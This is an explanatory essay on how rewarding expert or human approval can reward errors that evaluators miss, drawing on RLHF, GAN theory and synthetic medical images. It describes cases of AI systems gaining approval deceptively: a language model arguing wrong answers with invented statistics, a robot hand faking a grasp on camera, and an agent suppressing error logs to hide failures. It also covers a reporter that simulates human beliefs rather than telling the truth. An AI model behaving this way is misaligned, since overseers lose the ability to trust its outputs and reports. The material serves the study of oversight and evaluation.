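# When rewarding plausibility to experts amounts to rewarding undetectable error

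## Expert approval as a stand-in for correctness

Many AI systems learn from experts' judgments. A pathologist marks generated images of blood cells as believable or not, or a programmer says whether a piece of code looks right, and training pushes the system towards outputs that experts approve. This approval stands in for correctness, which is harder to establish. But experts also approve wrong outputs when they miss the error, and training rewards these in the same way as correct ones because it relies only on the experts' approval.

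*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, a 2026 news item from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment in which 17 radiologists looked at X-rays, half of them synthetic. Before they knew what the study was about, they ranked images from ChatGPT for technical quality. When the researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, only 41% identified AI-generated images. Once they knew, they sorted real from synthetic with 75% accuracy on average. Individual accuracy ranged from 62% to 78% on chest X-rays from RoentGen, an image generator from Stanford. Suppose one of these radiologists calls a RoentGen chest X-ray real.

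*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the other example. A reader has three minutes to judge two possible answers to a question about a long article on open-access journals. A language model argues for the wrong answer, that redirecting funds would leave publishers with more money, and supports it with invented statistics about the gains to national economies. The reader approves: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

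A developer who trains on verdicts like these may be rewarding correctness, or may be rewarding errors that nobody catches. The reader plainly approved an error, but the radiologist's case is less clear. He was wrong about where the picture came from, but a synthetic X-ray is meant to look real, and the picture may show an anatomically possible chest. Whether his approval was a mistake that matters depends on what the image had to get right.

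### Rewards, and the models they train

A reward is a number computed for a system's output, which training adjusts the system to increase. In a video game, it can be the score. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods in which a system tries different actions and shifts towards those that brought more reward. It works best when someone can write the reward as a rule, but nobody can write such a rule for most of what people want from a machine.

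In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took the reward from people instead. Their method runs three processes side by side. The system acts in a simulated world, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more predicted reward. Pairs of clips of its behaviour, one to two seconds long, go to a person, who says which is better. A second neural network, the reward model, then adjusts its predictions to fit all the comparisons so far. The fit assumes that

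P(person prefers clip A to clip B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)),

where R_A and R_B are the predicted rewards added up over each clip. With equal rewards the person is as likely to choose one clip as the other, and a lead of one point makes the better clip the choice about 73% of the time. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers of language models use the same recipe with written answers in place of clips. Any reward that pays for expert approval, directly or through a model that predicts it, is an approval reward.

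Christiano and colleagues' method allows for human error by assuming that the person chooses at random one time in ten. Such random errors average out over hundreds of comparisons. But if people make a mistake in the same direction every time, the fitting procedure can't distinguish it from a preference, and the reward model learns it as one.

One of the two kinds of image generator that matter most is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random noise into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training rewards the generator for making the discriminator err, so the discriminator acts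 as a judge that the generator learns to get past, though no human takes part.

A diffusion model such as RoentGen starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, a trained network estimates which change would make the picture more probable, given the real images in the training set and a label such as a cell type. The program then changes the picture slightly in that direction and adds some fresh noise. Standard training involves no judge, but a developer can add a reward for a specialist's approval afterwards. In *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023) first trained a diffusion model on 2,048 real images of bone marrow cells. A pathologist then flagged implausible synthetic cells, and the team fitted a reward model to the flags and used it to steer a further round of training.

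### Correctness, ratings and the proxy for ratings

Talk of "the reward" in such systems conflates three quantities that Wen and colleagues separate. The first is true correctness (R*), which is what the developer wants. The second is human ratings, which are people's judgments of the outputs under ordinary conditions. The third is an automatic, easily computed proxy for those ratings, usually a reward model. Training directly raises only the proxy. Wen and colleagues' two tasks show how much the three can differ.

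| | Questions about a long text | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | The answer that 3 to 5 people chose without a time limit | The program passes every test, 34 on average |
| Human ratings | One reader's verdict within 3 minutes | One programmer's verdict within 10 minutes, with the option of running tests |
| Proxy | A network that predicts people's verdicts or preferences | The program passes the two simplest tests |

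In the reading task, even "true correctness" is a human judgment, which differs from an approval only in that more people made it and they had more time. Ground truth, the independently established right answer, often comes from such judgments. In the programming task, the proxy is a hand-made rule that the researchers chose after watching how their programmers worked. The programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with the rule (0.59) than with whether the program was actually correct (0.49).

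A system can exploit the gap between a proxy and human ratings, or the gap between those ratings and correctness. Wen and colleagues cite a summariser from 2017 that scored well on an automatic measure of word overlap while producing barely readable text. They argue that such exploits do limited harm because anyone who looks at the output can reject it. The second gap is worse because looking at the output may not reveal the error. In one of their cases, a model had to say whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. The correct answer is robots, but the model chose "alien race" both before and after RLHF. The evaluator of the pre-RLHF answer objected that the quoted passage did not support the claim, while the evaluator of the post-RLHF answer found the quotations sufficient and accepted it.

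The second answer is an undetected error, meaning a wrong output that the judge approved with the time, tools and information available. The share of an approval reward that goes to such errors depends on the judge's approval rates for wrong and right outputs. In experiments with language models, RLHF has raised approval while barely raising correctness.

### Three things a generated image can get right

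An answer to a reading question is right or wrong, but a generated medical image can be right in one respect and wrong in another. Three respects need to be distinguished.

A medical image can be anatomically possible, with ribs that join where real ribs join and a cell nucleus of a shape that occurs in nature. It can match its label or its patient, so that an image labeled "lung mass" contains a lung mass, or an image presented as Mrs Smith's chest shows what is in her chest. A set of images can also have the right frequencies, with enlarged hearts and healthy lungs in the proportions its users need.

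A realism rating is mainly evidence about whether the anatomy in an image is possible. A radiologist who notices an impossible collarbone will call the image fake, so a verdict of "real" is some evidence that the radiologist noticed nothing impossible. It is much weaker evidence that the image shows the disease and finding it is supposed to show. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, told four radiologists which disease and which finding each X-ray should show, and asked only whether the image was real or synthetic. The radiologists recognised 45% of the synthetic images. The researchers warn against treating the other 55% as validated pictures of disease, since nobody had checked the diagnosis, its severity or its anatomical extent.

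In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023) tested both whether radiologists could spot generated images and whether they could recognise the intended findings in them. The five radiologists caught 53.5% of the images from a GAN, no better than guessing. When they sorted generated images into four categories, they recognised fluid around the lung and enlarged hearts more than 80% of the time, but they found a lung mass in only 25% of the images meant to show one, the rate expected from guessing. A set of images can therefore pass as real while one of its labels is close to useless to an expert reader. Some of the failure comes from the study's low resolution of 256 by 256 pixels rather than from the generator. At that resolution, the radiologists found only 38.5% of masses in real X-rays, and the difference between the two figures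 fell just short of statistical significance.

An expert can judge whether an image matches its label if given the label and asked to compare them. Sun and colleagues had their pathologist check size, colour, nucleus and other features against the declared cell type. They also gave the reward model real images with shuffled labels, marked as implausible wherever the label no longer fitted, so that it would learn to penalise a flawless cell of the wrong type. To judge whether an image matches a patient, an expert also needs information about that patient. In *RoentMod* (2026), Cooke, Jung and colleagues describe a model that edits a real person's chest X-ray to add a disease. They tested separately whether the result was realistic and followed the instruction, whether the edit had introduced unrelated conditions, and whether the image still showed the same person.

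An expert who looks at one image at a time can't judge how often each condition appears in the whole set. In the real training images that Myong and colleagues used, 4.5% showed an enlarged heart and 56% showed no disease. They added generated images until each of their four categories made up 25%, so that a diagnostic program would have enough examples of the rarer conditions. The proportions were right for that use, but they would be badly wrong as an estimate of how common each condition is among hospital patients, and no radiologist could tell from any single image. GANs can also distort frequencies by accident. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different noise inputs into the same output. If a generator produced the same excellent chest X-ray every time, experts rating one image at a time would still give it a perfect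 realism rating.

### Why developers use approval at all

Developers train on expert approval because correctness is harder to establish. Often it takes a lot of work. In the reading task, getting the right answers required several people to work without a time limit through passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Sometimes the answer comes late, as when a biopsy identifies a shadow on a lung weeks after the radiologist's report. And sometimes there is no correct answer to check against. A synthetic chest X-ray has no corresponding patient, and Sun and colleagues point out that no ground truth defines what makes a synthetic image good. Lambert gives much the same reason for language models in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: developers cannot write down exactly what people want from an answer, so they tune on people's preferences as a proxy.

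Ratings also take people's time, and no one can grade all of the thousands of hours of practice a system may need, which is why the reward model exists. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their systems' interactions with the simulated world. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

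Approval also did well on tasks where the researchers could check it against the true reward. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. In the driving game Enduro, it beat one standard algorithm that learned from the game's own score, because people rewarded progress towards overtaking a car as well as the overtaking itself. In these tasks a person could see what counted, such as whether the robot was upright or the car was gaining. But the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level of the game Q*bert, where Christiano and colleagues suspected that the short clips confused people.

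When the researchers in this early work collected all their comparisons at the start and never updated the reward model, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it rallied endlessly. The fault was in the reward model as a proxy for human judgment. Anyone watching would rate this play poorly, so new comparisons would correct the model.

The other case, the robot hand, appears in the announcement and not in the paper. The researchers wanted a simulated robot to grasp an object, and evaluators judged its attempts from video. OpenAI reported in June 2017 that the robot instead held its empty hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on video. Fresh comparisons would not have helped, because every evaluator with the same camera angle would have approved again, and their approval would have reinforced the reward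 model's error. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth and recognize the false grasp. They did not change the learning method.

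## What an approval reward pays for

Three numbers determine how much of an approval reward goes to undetected errors. Let p be the share of a system's outputs that are correct. The judge approves a share s of the correct outputs (the recognition rate) and a share f of the wrong ones (the false approval rate). Correct outputs then bring in p·s of approval and wrong ones bring in (1 − p)·f, so

expected approval = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

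Medical statisticians know this relation from screening tests. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen used it to correct estimates of a condition's prevalence for test errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In one of its examples, a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 overestimates a system's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

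If that judge reviews 100 outputs from a system that is right 60% of the time, the judge approves 54 correct ones and 12 wrong ones. The approval rate is 66%, and 18% of the reward goes to errors.

### Three ways to raise approval

Training can raise the 66% approval rate by making more outputs correct. Each extra percentage point of correctness adds s − f, or 0.6 points of approval, because an output with a 90% chance of approval replaces one with a 30% chance. Training can also make correct outputs easier to recognise, which adds p, or 0.6 points, for each point s rises, or make wrong outputs harder to catch, which adds 1 − p, or 0.4 points, for each point f rises.

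The false approval rate f is an average over the errors the system makes, so it can rise even if the judge gets no worse. It goes up when the system makes fewer clumsy errors and more subtle ones. The table keeps s at 0.9 and shows the effect of doubling f, first on this task and then on a harder one.

| | Correct | f | Approval | Errors among approved outputs | Gain per point of correctness | Gain per point of f |
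|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | 60% | 0.3 | 66% | 18% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Easier task, errors better hidden | 60% | 0.6 | 78% | 31% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Hard task | 20% | 0.3 | 42% | 57% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Hard task, errors better hidden | 20% | 0.6 | 66% | 73% | 0.3 | 0.8 |

On the easier task, approval rises by 12 points while correctness does not change. A developer who watched only approval would have seen the same rise if correctness had gone from 60% to 80%. Further gains in correctness also now raise approval by only half as much as before, because the judge approves so many wrong outputs that replacing one with a right answer adds little. As a result, improving correctness on this task now raises approval less than an equal improvement in concealment, whereas before it raised approval more.

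On the hard task, concealing errors raises the reward more per point than improving correctness does, even at the start, because there are four wrong outputs for every correct one. With this judge, that holds whenever fewer than 40% of outputs are correct. Training also depends on how hard each point is to gain. On a hard problem, a point of correctness may require an ability that the system lacks, while a point of f may require only a more confident tone. Where convincing fakes are difficult to make, a point of f is harder to gain than a point of correctness.

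A recognition rate below 1 is also harmful. The judge in the example rejects 6 correct outputs in every 100. A system can recover the lost approvals by explaining itself more clearly, which is welcome, or by dropping correct outputs that look odd in favour of familiar ones. A pathologist who flagged a rare but real cell shape as implausible would teach the generator to leave it out.

### Whether correct answers win in the end

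There is a serious case that none of this matters much in the long run. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a common training method in which a model writes several answers to each question and is trained to make those with above-average rewards more likely. They prove that, for given error rates, only the sign of s − f decides the outcome. If the judge approves correct answers more often than wrong ones, wrong answers eventually disappear, and a noisy judge only slows this down. When they added artificial noise to the rewards in a programming task, the model went from improving to getting worse at the point where s equals f. Both values of f in the table are below 0.9, so by this account the system would end up correct either way.

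But the model gives every wrong answer to a question the same chance of approval, whereas real judges miss some kinds of error more than others. Suppose that 30% of a system's wrong answers contain an error that the judge never notices, and the other 70% contain errors that the judge always notices. The average f is still 0.3, but the judge approves the unnoticed error every time and a correct answer only nine times in ten. A system that maximises approval will end up making only that error, at which point f is 1 and s − f is negative. If the judge caught the error one time in five, correct answers would be approved more often than any wrong answer. The outcome therefore depends on whether the system can produce some wrong answer that gets approved more often than the correct ones, which can't be determined from the average f. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates may drift as system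 and judge change together, in which case their formula gives only the direction of learning at a given moment. Training also can't reinforce a correct answer that the system never produces, as they point out, so every approval on such a question rewards an error.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) gives their view some support. It studied programming models trained against test suites too weak to catch every bug. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow in any of three model families, and in one it shrank. But in one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, and the bugs clustered in tasks that the researchers could predict in advance. These results are reassuring about test suites but are weaker evidence about human readers, who can be swayed by a confident tone that wouldn't help a program pass a test.

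Counting a judge's mistakes can also overstate the harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically, for a simplified kind of model, that some reward errors have almost no effect and others help. An undeserved reward for an output that the system almost never produces has a negligible effect, because that output rarely comes up in training. A judge who is too harsh on mediocre answers can speed training up, because a system that gets steady reward for half-right answers may get stuck on them. High reward is still harmful when it goes to a bad output that the system already tends to produce, such as a fluent wrong answer from a language model.

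### Why more verdicts do not settle the matter

Two systems in the table have the same approval rate, 66%, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 20%. Collecting more verdicts would make the estimate of the approval rate more precise but wouldn't help tell the two systems apart.

The same problem affects individual outputs. We can treat the experts' verdict as a function that takes an output and returns "approve" or "reject". A developer may describe this function as "the experts judge it right". If the experts approve whatever they can find no flaw in, "the experts find no flaw" describes the same function. A million more verdicts from the same experts under the same conditions would determine the function completely, but training on it would still reward correct outputs and undetected errors equally. Some experts do more than look for flaws. For example, a mathematician may derive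 a result herself before she reads the proof. That lowers f, though she will still miss any mistake she shares with the proof. As long as s exceeds f, an approved output is more likely to be correct than a rejected one, but we can't tell from the verdicts how much more likely.

To find out, someone has to know the truth about some of the outputs. With s and f in hand, the approval formula turns round to give

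p = (approval − f) / (s − f).

Lee and colleagues estimate s and f from a sample that people have labelled correctly. In one of their cases, about 200 labelled examples narrow the estimate of accuracy to a range of ten percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor and s − f is small. A three-point error in measured approval shifts the estimate of correctness by five points when s − f is 0.6, and by thirty when it is 0.1. If a judge reports no failures at all, there is nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies automatic judges of AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a reported failure rate of zero puts no bound on the true rate without independent human data.

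Training on approval also makes earlier calibrations unreliable. A developer who measured f = 0.3 before training and then saw 78% approval would calculate that the system is right 80% of the time. If f had meanwhile risen to 0.6, the true figure would still be 60%. Reusing a calibration assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new outputs, but training against the judge rewards outputs that violate that assumption.

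When a correct answer and a wrong one seem equally plausible to an expert, telling them apart requires information the expert doesn't have. It can come from a biopsy, a full set of tests or a measurement. It can also come from a judge who knows more, such as a reader without a time limit, a colleague who planted the error, or a debate opponent who points it out.

The distinction does little harm when f is low. If f is 0.01, errors make up less than 1% of approved outputs on the easier task and about 4% on the hard one. But f has to stay low for the errors the system learns to make during training, as well as for those it made at the start. A GAN's discriminator with unlimited capacity would be an ideal judge of this kind. The distinction also does little harm where being correct is the easiest way to look correct. The simulated robot that learned backflips from human comparisons had no easier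 way to look as if it was doing a backflip than to do one.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The robot hand could win approval more easily by seeming to grasp an object than by grasping it, because the evaluators saw only one camera angle. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does in general when evaluators see only part of what happened. In its model, an evaluator sees a record of events, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what could have produced it. She values the record at the average worth of those possibilities, then compares records as in standard RLHF. The reward model learns how good the events look to her, and training maximises that.

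They define two errors for any course of events. The overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which its true value exceeds its apparent value. Either error is zero if there is no such excess. For outputs that are simply right or wrong, the average overestimation error is (1 − p)·f and the average underestimation error is p·(1 − s). In the first example above, these are 12 and 6 points, so approval exceeds correctness by 6 points.

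A system shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than that of the truly best behaviour and it also looks better to the evaluator. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. A system shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than that of the best behaviour but it actually does worse, so that it has given up too much to prove its good work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting with an adviser going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

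Their main theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same record. If no behaviour both looks best and is truly best, then the behaviour RLHF favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall.

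A small example shows both failures. An agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and may then try to install a second package called CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which subtracts one more point. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent either stopped there or hid a failed CUDA installation. The table gives the value of each behaviour in two versions of the example.

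| | CUDA installs 50% of the time; evaluator suspects a hidden failure with probability 50% | CUDA installs 10% of the time; evaluator suspects a hidden failure with probability 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | worth 1.0, looks like −2.0 | worth 1.0, looks like −4.4 |
| Try CUDA openly | worth 3.5, looks like 3.5 | worth −2.5, looks like −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | worth 3.0, looks like 4.5 | worth −3.4, looks like −2.9 |

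In the first version, the open attempt is best, but hiding errors looks better because the evaluator gives a silent log the benefit of the doubt half the time. RLHF therefore picks the agent that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. The evaluator's suspicion would have to exceed 83% before RLHF favored the open agent. In the second version, CUDA almost never installs, so the agent should stop after the driver. But the evaluator is now so suspicious of silence that stopping looks terrible, and RLHF picks an agent that makes a probably futile attempt in full view. This is overjustification, and it results from the same suspicion that would prevent deceptive inflation in the first version.

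RLHF wrongly assumes that the evaluator sees everything, and correcting that assumption only partly solves the problem. Lang and colleagues made the learning algorithm account for the limited view of a simulated evaluator, whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. This fixed three of four test cases, one of them by what they call luck. In the remaining case, the first version of the CUDA example, the agent went on hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices are consistent with a reward that values success with suppressed messages very highly. No number of comparisons can rule that reward out. Real evaluators' beliefs are also unknown, and they differ from person to person.

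In the model, an evaluator who knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly would not be fooled. If the agent always hid its failures, she would read a silent log as a failure and value hiding errors at 3.0, its true worth. But the system's behaviour is what she is trying to find out, and it changes during training. Lang and colleagues call such an evaluator unrealistic, and they say the same of their own assumption that people average over everything that might have happened. They expect real evaluators to do at least as badly as that assumption implies. Their model deals with missing information, so it fits someone reading a log better than a radiologist who has the whole image and overlooks the flaw.

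### The truthful reporter and the human simulator

If the evaluator can't see what happened, she might ask the system. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers how to train a system to answer such questions truthfully. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the plan whose predicted video people would rate highest. That plan may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict what the camera would show afterwards, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. So the developers add a second component, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?"

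People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter trains only on those. Two very different reporters would score equally well in this training. The direct translator looks up the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The person's belief is correct on every training question, so both reporters give the same answers. But when a plan removes the diamond and fools people watching the video, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

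If the human labels contain even one mistake, the simulator has the advantage because it reproduces the mistake and the translator doesn't. In the approval formula, a perfect simulator has s = 1 and f = 1, so the evaluator approves everything it reports, regardless of how much of it is true. The translator reports the truth, so it loses approval exactly where the evaluator is wrong.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for training data that would separate a reporter that looks up the answer from one that simulates a person. For instance, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result herself, since she knows what she did. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would fail on this data. One that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could devise would pass, but would still miss a trick that relies on physics no human knows. They also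 consider penalising complicated reporters, on the theory that looking up an answer is simpler than simulating a person. This fails if the predictor represents the world so differently from people that translating its representation is more complex than the simulation. They find penalising slow reporters more promising but leave the question open.

They reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. A critic can fairly answer that this shows what might happen, and that ordinary training may well produce the translator. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since made the dispute more precise by proving two results in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system capable enough to behave optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator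 makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable systems may produce either a translator or a simulator. The second result gives no probability of getting a simulator, so the critic may still be right, but it shows that feedback on behaviour alone, however good, can't guarantee a translator.

That leaves methods that look inside the network. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations could usually recover the right answer even when the models gave the wrong one. The researchers could score the classifiers because they already had the right answers.

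## Generators that learn to fool a network or a viewer

Training rewards a GAN's generator only for fooling the discriminator, a network that classifies images as real or generated. The generator never receives a real image, so everything it learns about faces or X-rays comes from the discriminator's assessments of its outputs. GAN theory is unusually complete, and it gives exact conditions under which a generator can fool the discriminator only if its outputs as a whole are right, meaning that it produces each possible image exactly as often as that image occurs in the real data.

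### A discriminator without limits

Let D(x) be the probability that the discriminator gives to image x being real. Goodfellow and colleagues have the two networks compete over a single number:

V = (average of log D(x) over real images) + (average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images).

V is high when the discriminator's output, D, is near 1 on real images and near 0 on generated ones. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise V and adjusting the generator to lower it. Early on, the discriminator rejects everything the generator makes with near certainty, so small improvements barely change V. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore train the generator to raise log D(x) on its own images instead, which leads to the same end point but gives a stronger signal at the start.

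Now hold the generator fixed and look for the best discriminator. If an image has probability p_data among real images and p_gen among generated ones, it contributes p_data·log D + p_gen·log(1 − D) to V. That expression is highest at

D = p_data / (p_data + p_gen).

Suppose 20% of real faces wear glasses but only 5% of generated ones do, and the faces are otherwise alike. The best discriminator gives a face with glasses a 0.80 probability of being real (0.20 / 0.25) and a face without them 0.46 (0.80 / 1.75). The generator can then raise its reward by producing more faces with glasses. This discriminator judges one image at a time, as a radiologist does in a realism test, but it can still penalise wrong frequencies because its scores reflect exactly how common each image is in both sources.

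With the best discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore can't lower V below −log 4, about −1.39. V reaches that value only if p_gen equals p_data for every image, and the discriminator then outputs one half for every image. In the glasses example, V is −1.33.

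The proof assumes that the discriminator can be any function. For training to reach the optimum, the discriminator must also be optimal after every change to the generator, and the generator's distribution must be free to change in any direction. Real networks have a fixed number of parameters and train on a finite set of examples. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that when both players are neural networks, the classical theorems about such games no longer guarantee that training converges. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their proof does not cover real networks and relied on the networks' good performance in practice.

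### A small stock of images that passes for a large one

A discriminator with only p parameters can fail to notice that a generator has a limited stock of images. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) consider a generator that outputs only images from a fixed stock that was drawn at random from the real distribution. They prove that if the stock holds roughly p/ε² images, times a logarithmic factor, then almost certainly no discriminator with p parameters can score more than ε above what it would get by answering one half every time. The proof assumes that the score is bounded and that small changes in the parameters produce only small changes in the discriminator's outputs.

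The theorem holds because p parameters can describe only so many meaningfully different discriminators, and a large enough random sample gives almost the same average as the full population under every one of them. An opinion poll works for a similar reason, since a few thousand voters can reproduce a whole country's answers to a short list of questions. Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because the limit is its capacity. By contrast, Arora and colleagues show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a smooth bell-shaped distribution and any finite sample from it is log 2, its maximum value. In the ideal theory the generator minimises this divergence, but the divergence can be at its maximum while the actual discriminator detects almost no difference.

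For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images, so the theorem alone doesn't predict a visibly repetitive generator. It also only shows that the training objective permits such a generator, and ordinary training might never find one.

In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) addressed that question by using the birthday paradox to estimate how many distinct images a GAN can produce. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 366 possible dates. More generally, a batch of s images drawn from N equally likely ones contains a repeat with probability of about 1 − exp(−s²/2N), so repeats become likely when s is near the square root of N. Arora and Zhang generated a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and looked through those pairs for near-duplicates. If batches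 of size s often contain one, the generator can probably produce no more than about s² distinct images.

Arora and Zhang trained DCGAN, a standard design of the time, on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. At least half of its batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate, which implies that it could produce fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces, less variety than in the training photographs. ALI, another design, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which implies about a million faces. Results were worst on small pictures of objects. A GAN that ranked as the best of its day on them produced duplicate cars in batches of 50, which suggests about 2,500 distinct cars, fewer than half of the 6,000 in the collection. The nearest training pictures looked quite different from the duplicates, so the generators weren't simply copying. When Arora and Zhang enlarged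 DCGAN's discriminator, variety grew nearly in proportion before levelling off. This fits the theory, though they call the test a crude first one.

The test misleads if a generator produces one image, say, 10% of the time and varies the rest enormously. A batch of 20 would then contain a repeat about 60% of the time, even though the generator can produce a huge number of different images. But such a generator is still badly flawed, because it produces that one image far too often.

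As with the repeated chest X-ray, rating images one at a time can't reveal this fault. A judge would have to compare hundreds of outputs with one another.

### Outputs that no feasible discriminator can reject

One response is to build a larger discriminator. An exponentially large one would work, since it could approximate every test that matters, but nobody can build one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) show in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* that, if a certain assumption from cryptography holds, a generator can get past every feasible discriminator without having learned the distribution. A discriminator is feasible here if its size, depth and sensitivity to its input grow no faster than some fixed power of m, the number of random values fed to the generator.

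Chen and colleagues assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string of bits into a longer one that no circuit of feasible size can distinguish from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. It is local if each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. The researchers need one that stretches m bits to at least m^c bits, for some constant c above 1. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but the researchers list several broad families of attack that provably fail against the leading candidate, a construction by Goldreich.

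Suppose such a function turns 100 coin flips into 200 bits. It can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, fewer than one in 10^30. Its output is therefore very far from uniformly distributed over 200-bit strings, yet no feasible test can distinguish a string it produced from a random one.

Chen and colleagues extend this to continuous outputs such as pixel values. Their theorem covers any target distribution that meets two conditions. A network of fixed depth and feasible size must be able to produce it from uniform random numbers, and it must be "diverse", meaning that no distribution concentrated on 2^m or fewer points comes close to it. They argue that any reasonable distribution of real-world images is diverse in the sense of not clustering around a few pictures. If the assumption holds, then for every sufficiently large m there is a generator, also of fixed depth and feasible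 size, with two properties:

- No feasible discriminator can tell its outputs from the target distribution, except with an advantage that shrinks faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.
- Its distribution stays at least a constant Wasserstein distance from the target. This distance is, roughly, how far one would have to move probability on average to turn one distribution into the other.

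Even discriminators far more complex than the generator will fail. Some other generator could produce the target perfectly, so the failure doesn't come from an impossible task.

Like the theorem on small stocks of images, this one shows that bad generators exist but leaves open whether training would ever produce them. The generator in the proof conceals its structure by cryptographic design, and there is no obvious reason why a network trained on photographs would learn such a design. Chen and colleagues trained neural networks to tell the output of Goldreich's construction from random bits, and the networks failed. That result supports the assumption more than it tells us about photographs. If the assumption holds, though, there is no general guarantee that a generator is close to the real distribution, even if it fools every discriminator anyone could build.

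### Human viewers in place of the network

Arora and colleagues point out that their result may apply to human vision. If the visual cortex works like a network of moderate capacity, a GAN's images can look real to people even though the GAN hasn't learned the true distribution.

Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *HYPE*, designed a standard test of how well generated images fool people. Crowd workers looked at 50 real and 50 generated images one at a time, without a time limit. They knew that half were fake, and they earned two cents for each correct answer. To qualify, each worker had first sorted at least 65% of real images and 65% of fake ones correctly. Thirty workers judged each model, and the model's score is the share of all images that they got wrong:

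score = ½ × (share of generated images called real + share of real images called fake).

At 50%, the workers do no better than guessing. The score exceeds 50% exactly when they call generated images real more often than they call real images real.

These results are now dated. On faces only 64 pixels wide, scores ranged from 3.8% for the weakest GAN to 50.7% for StyleGAN, then a new design. At 1,024 pixels, StyleGAN scored 27.6%. Generated baseball players fooled the workers about 2% of the time. People took no part in training these networks, yet StyleGAN's score on the small faces rose from 29.5% early in training to 50.3% late in it. Learning to fool a network therefore also made the generator better at fooling people.

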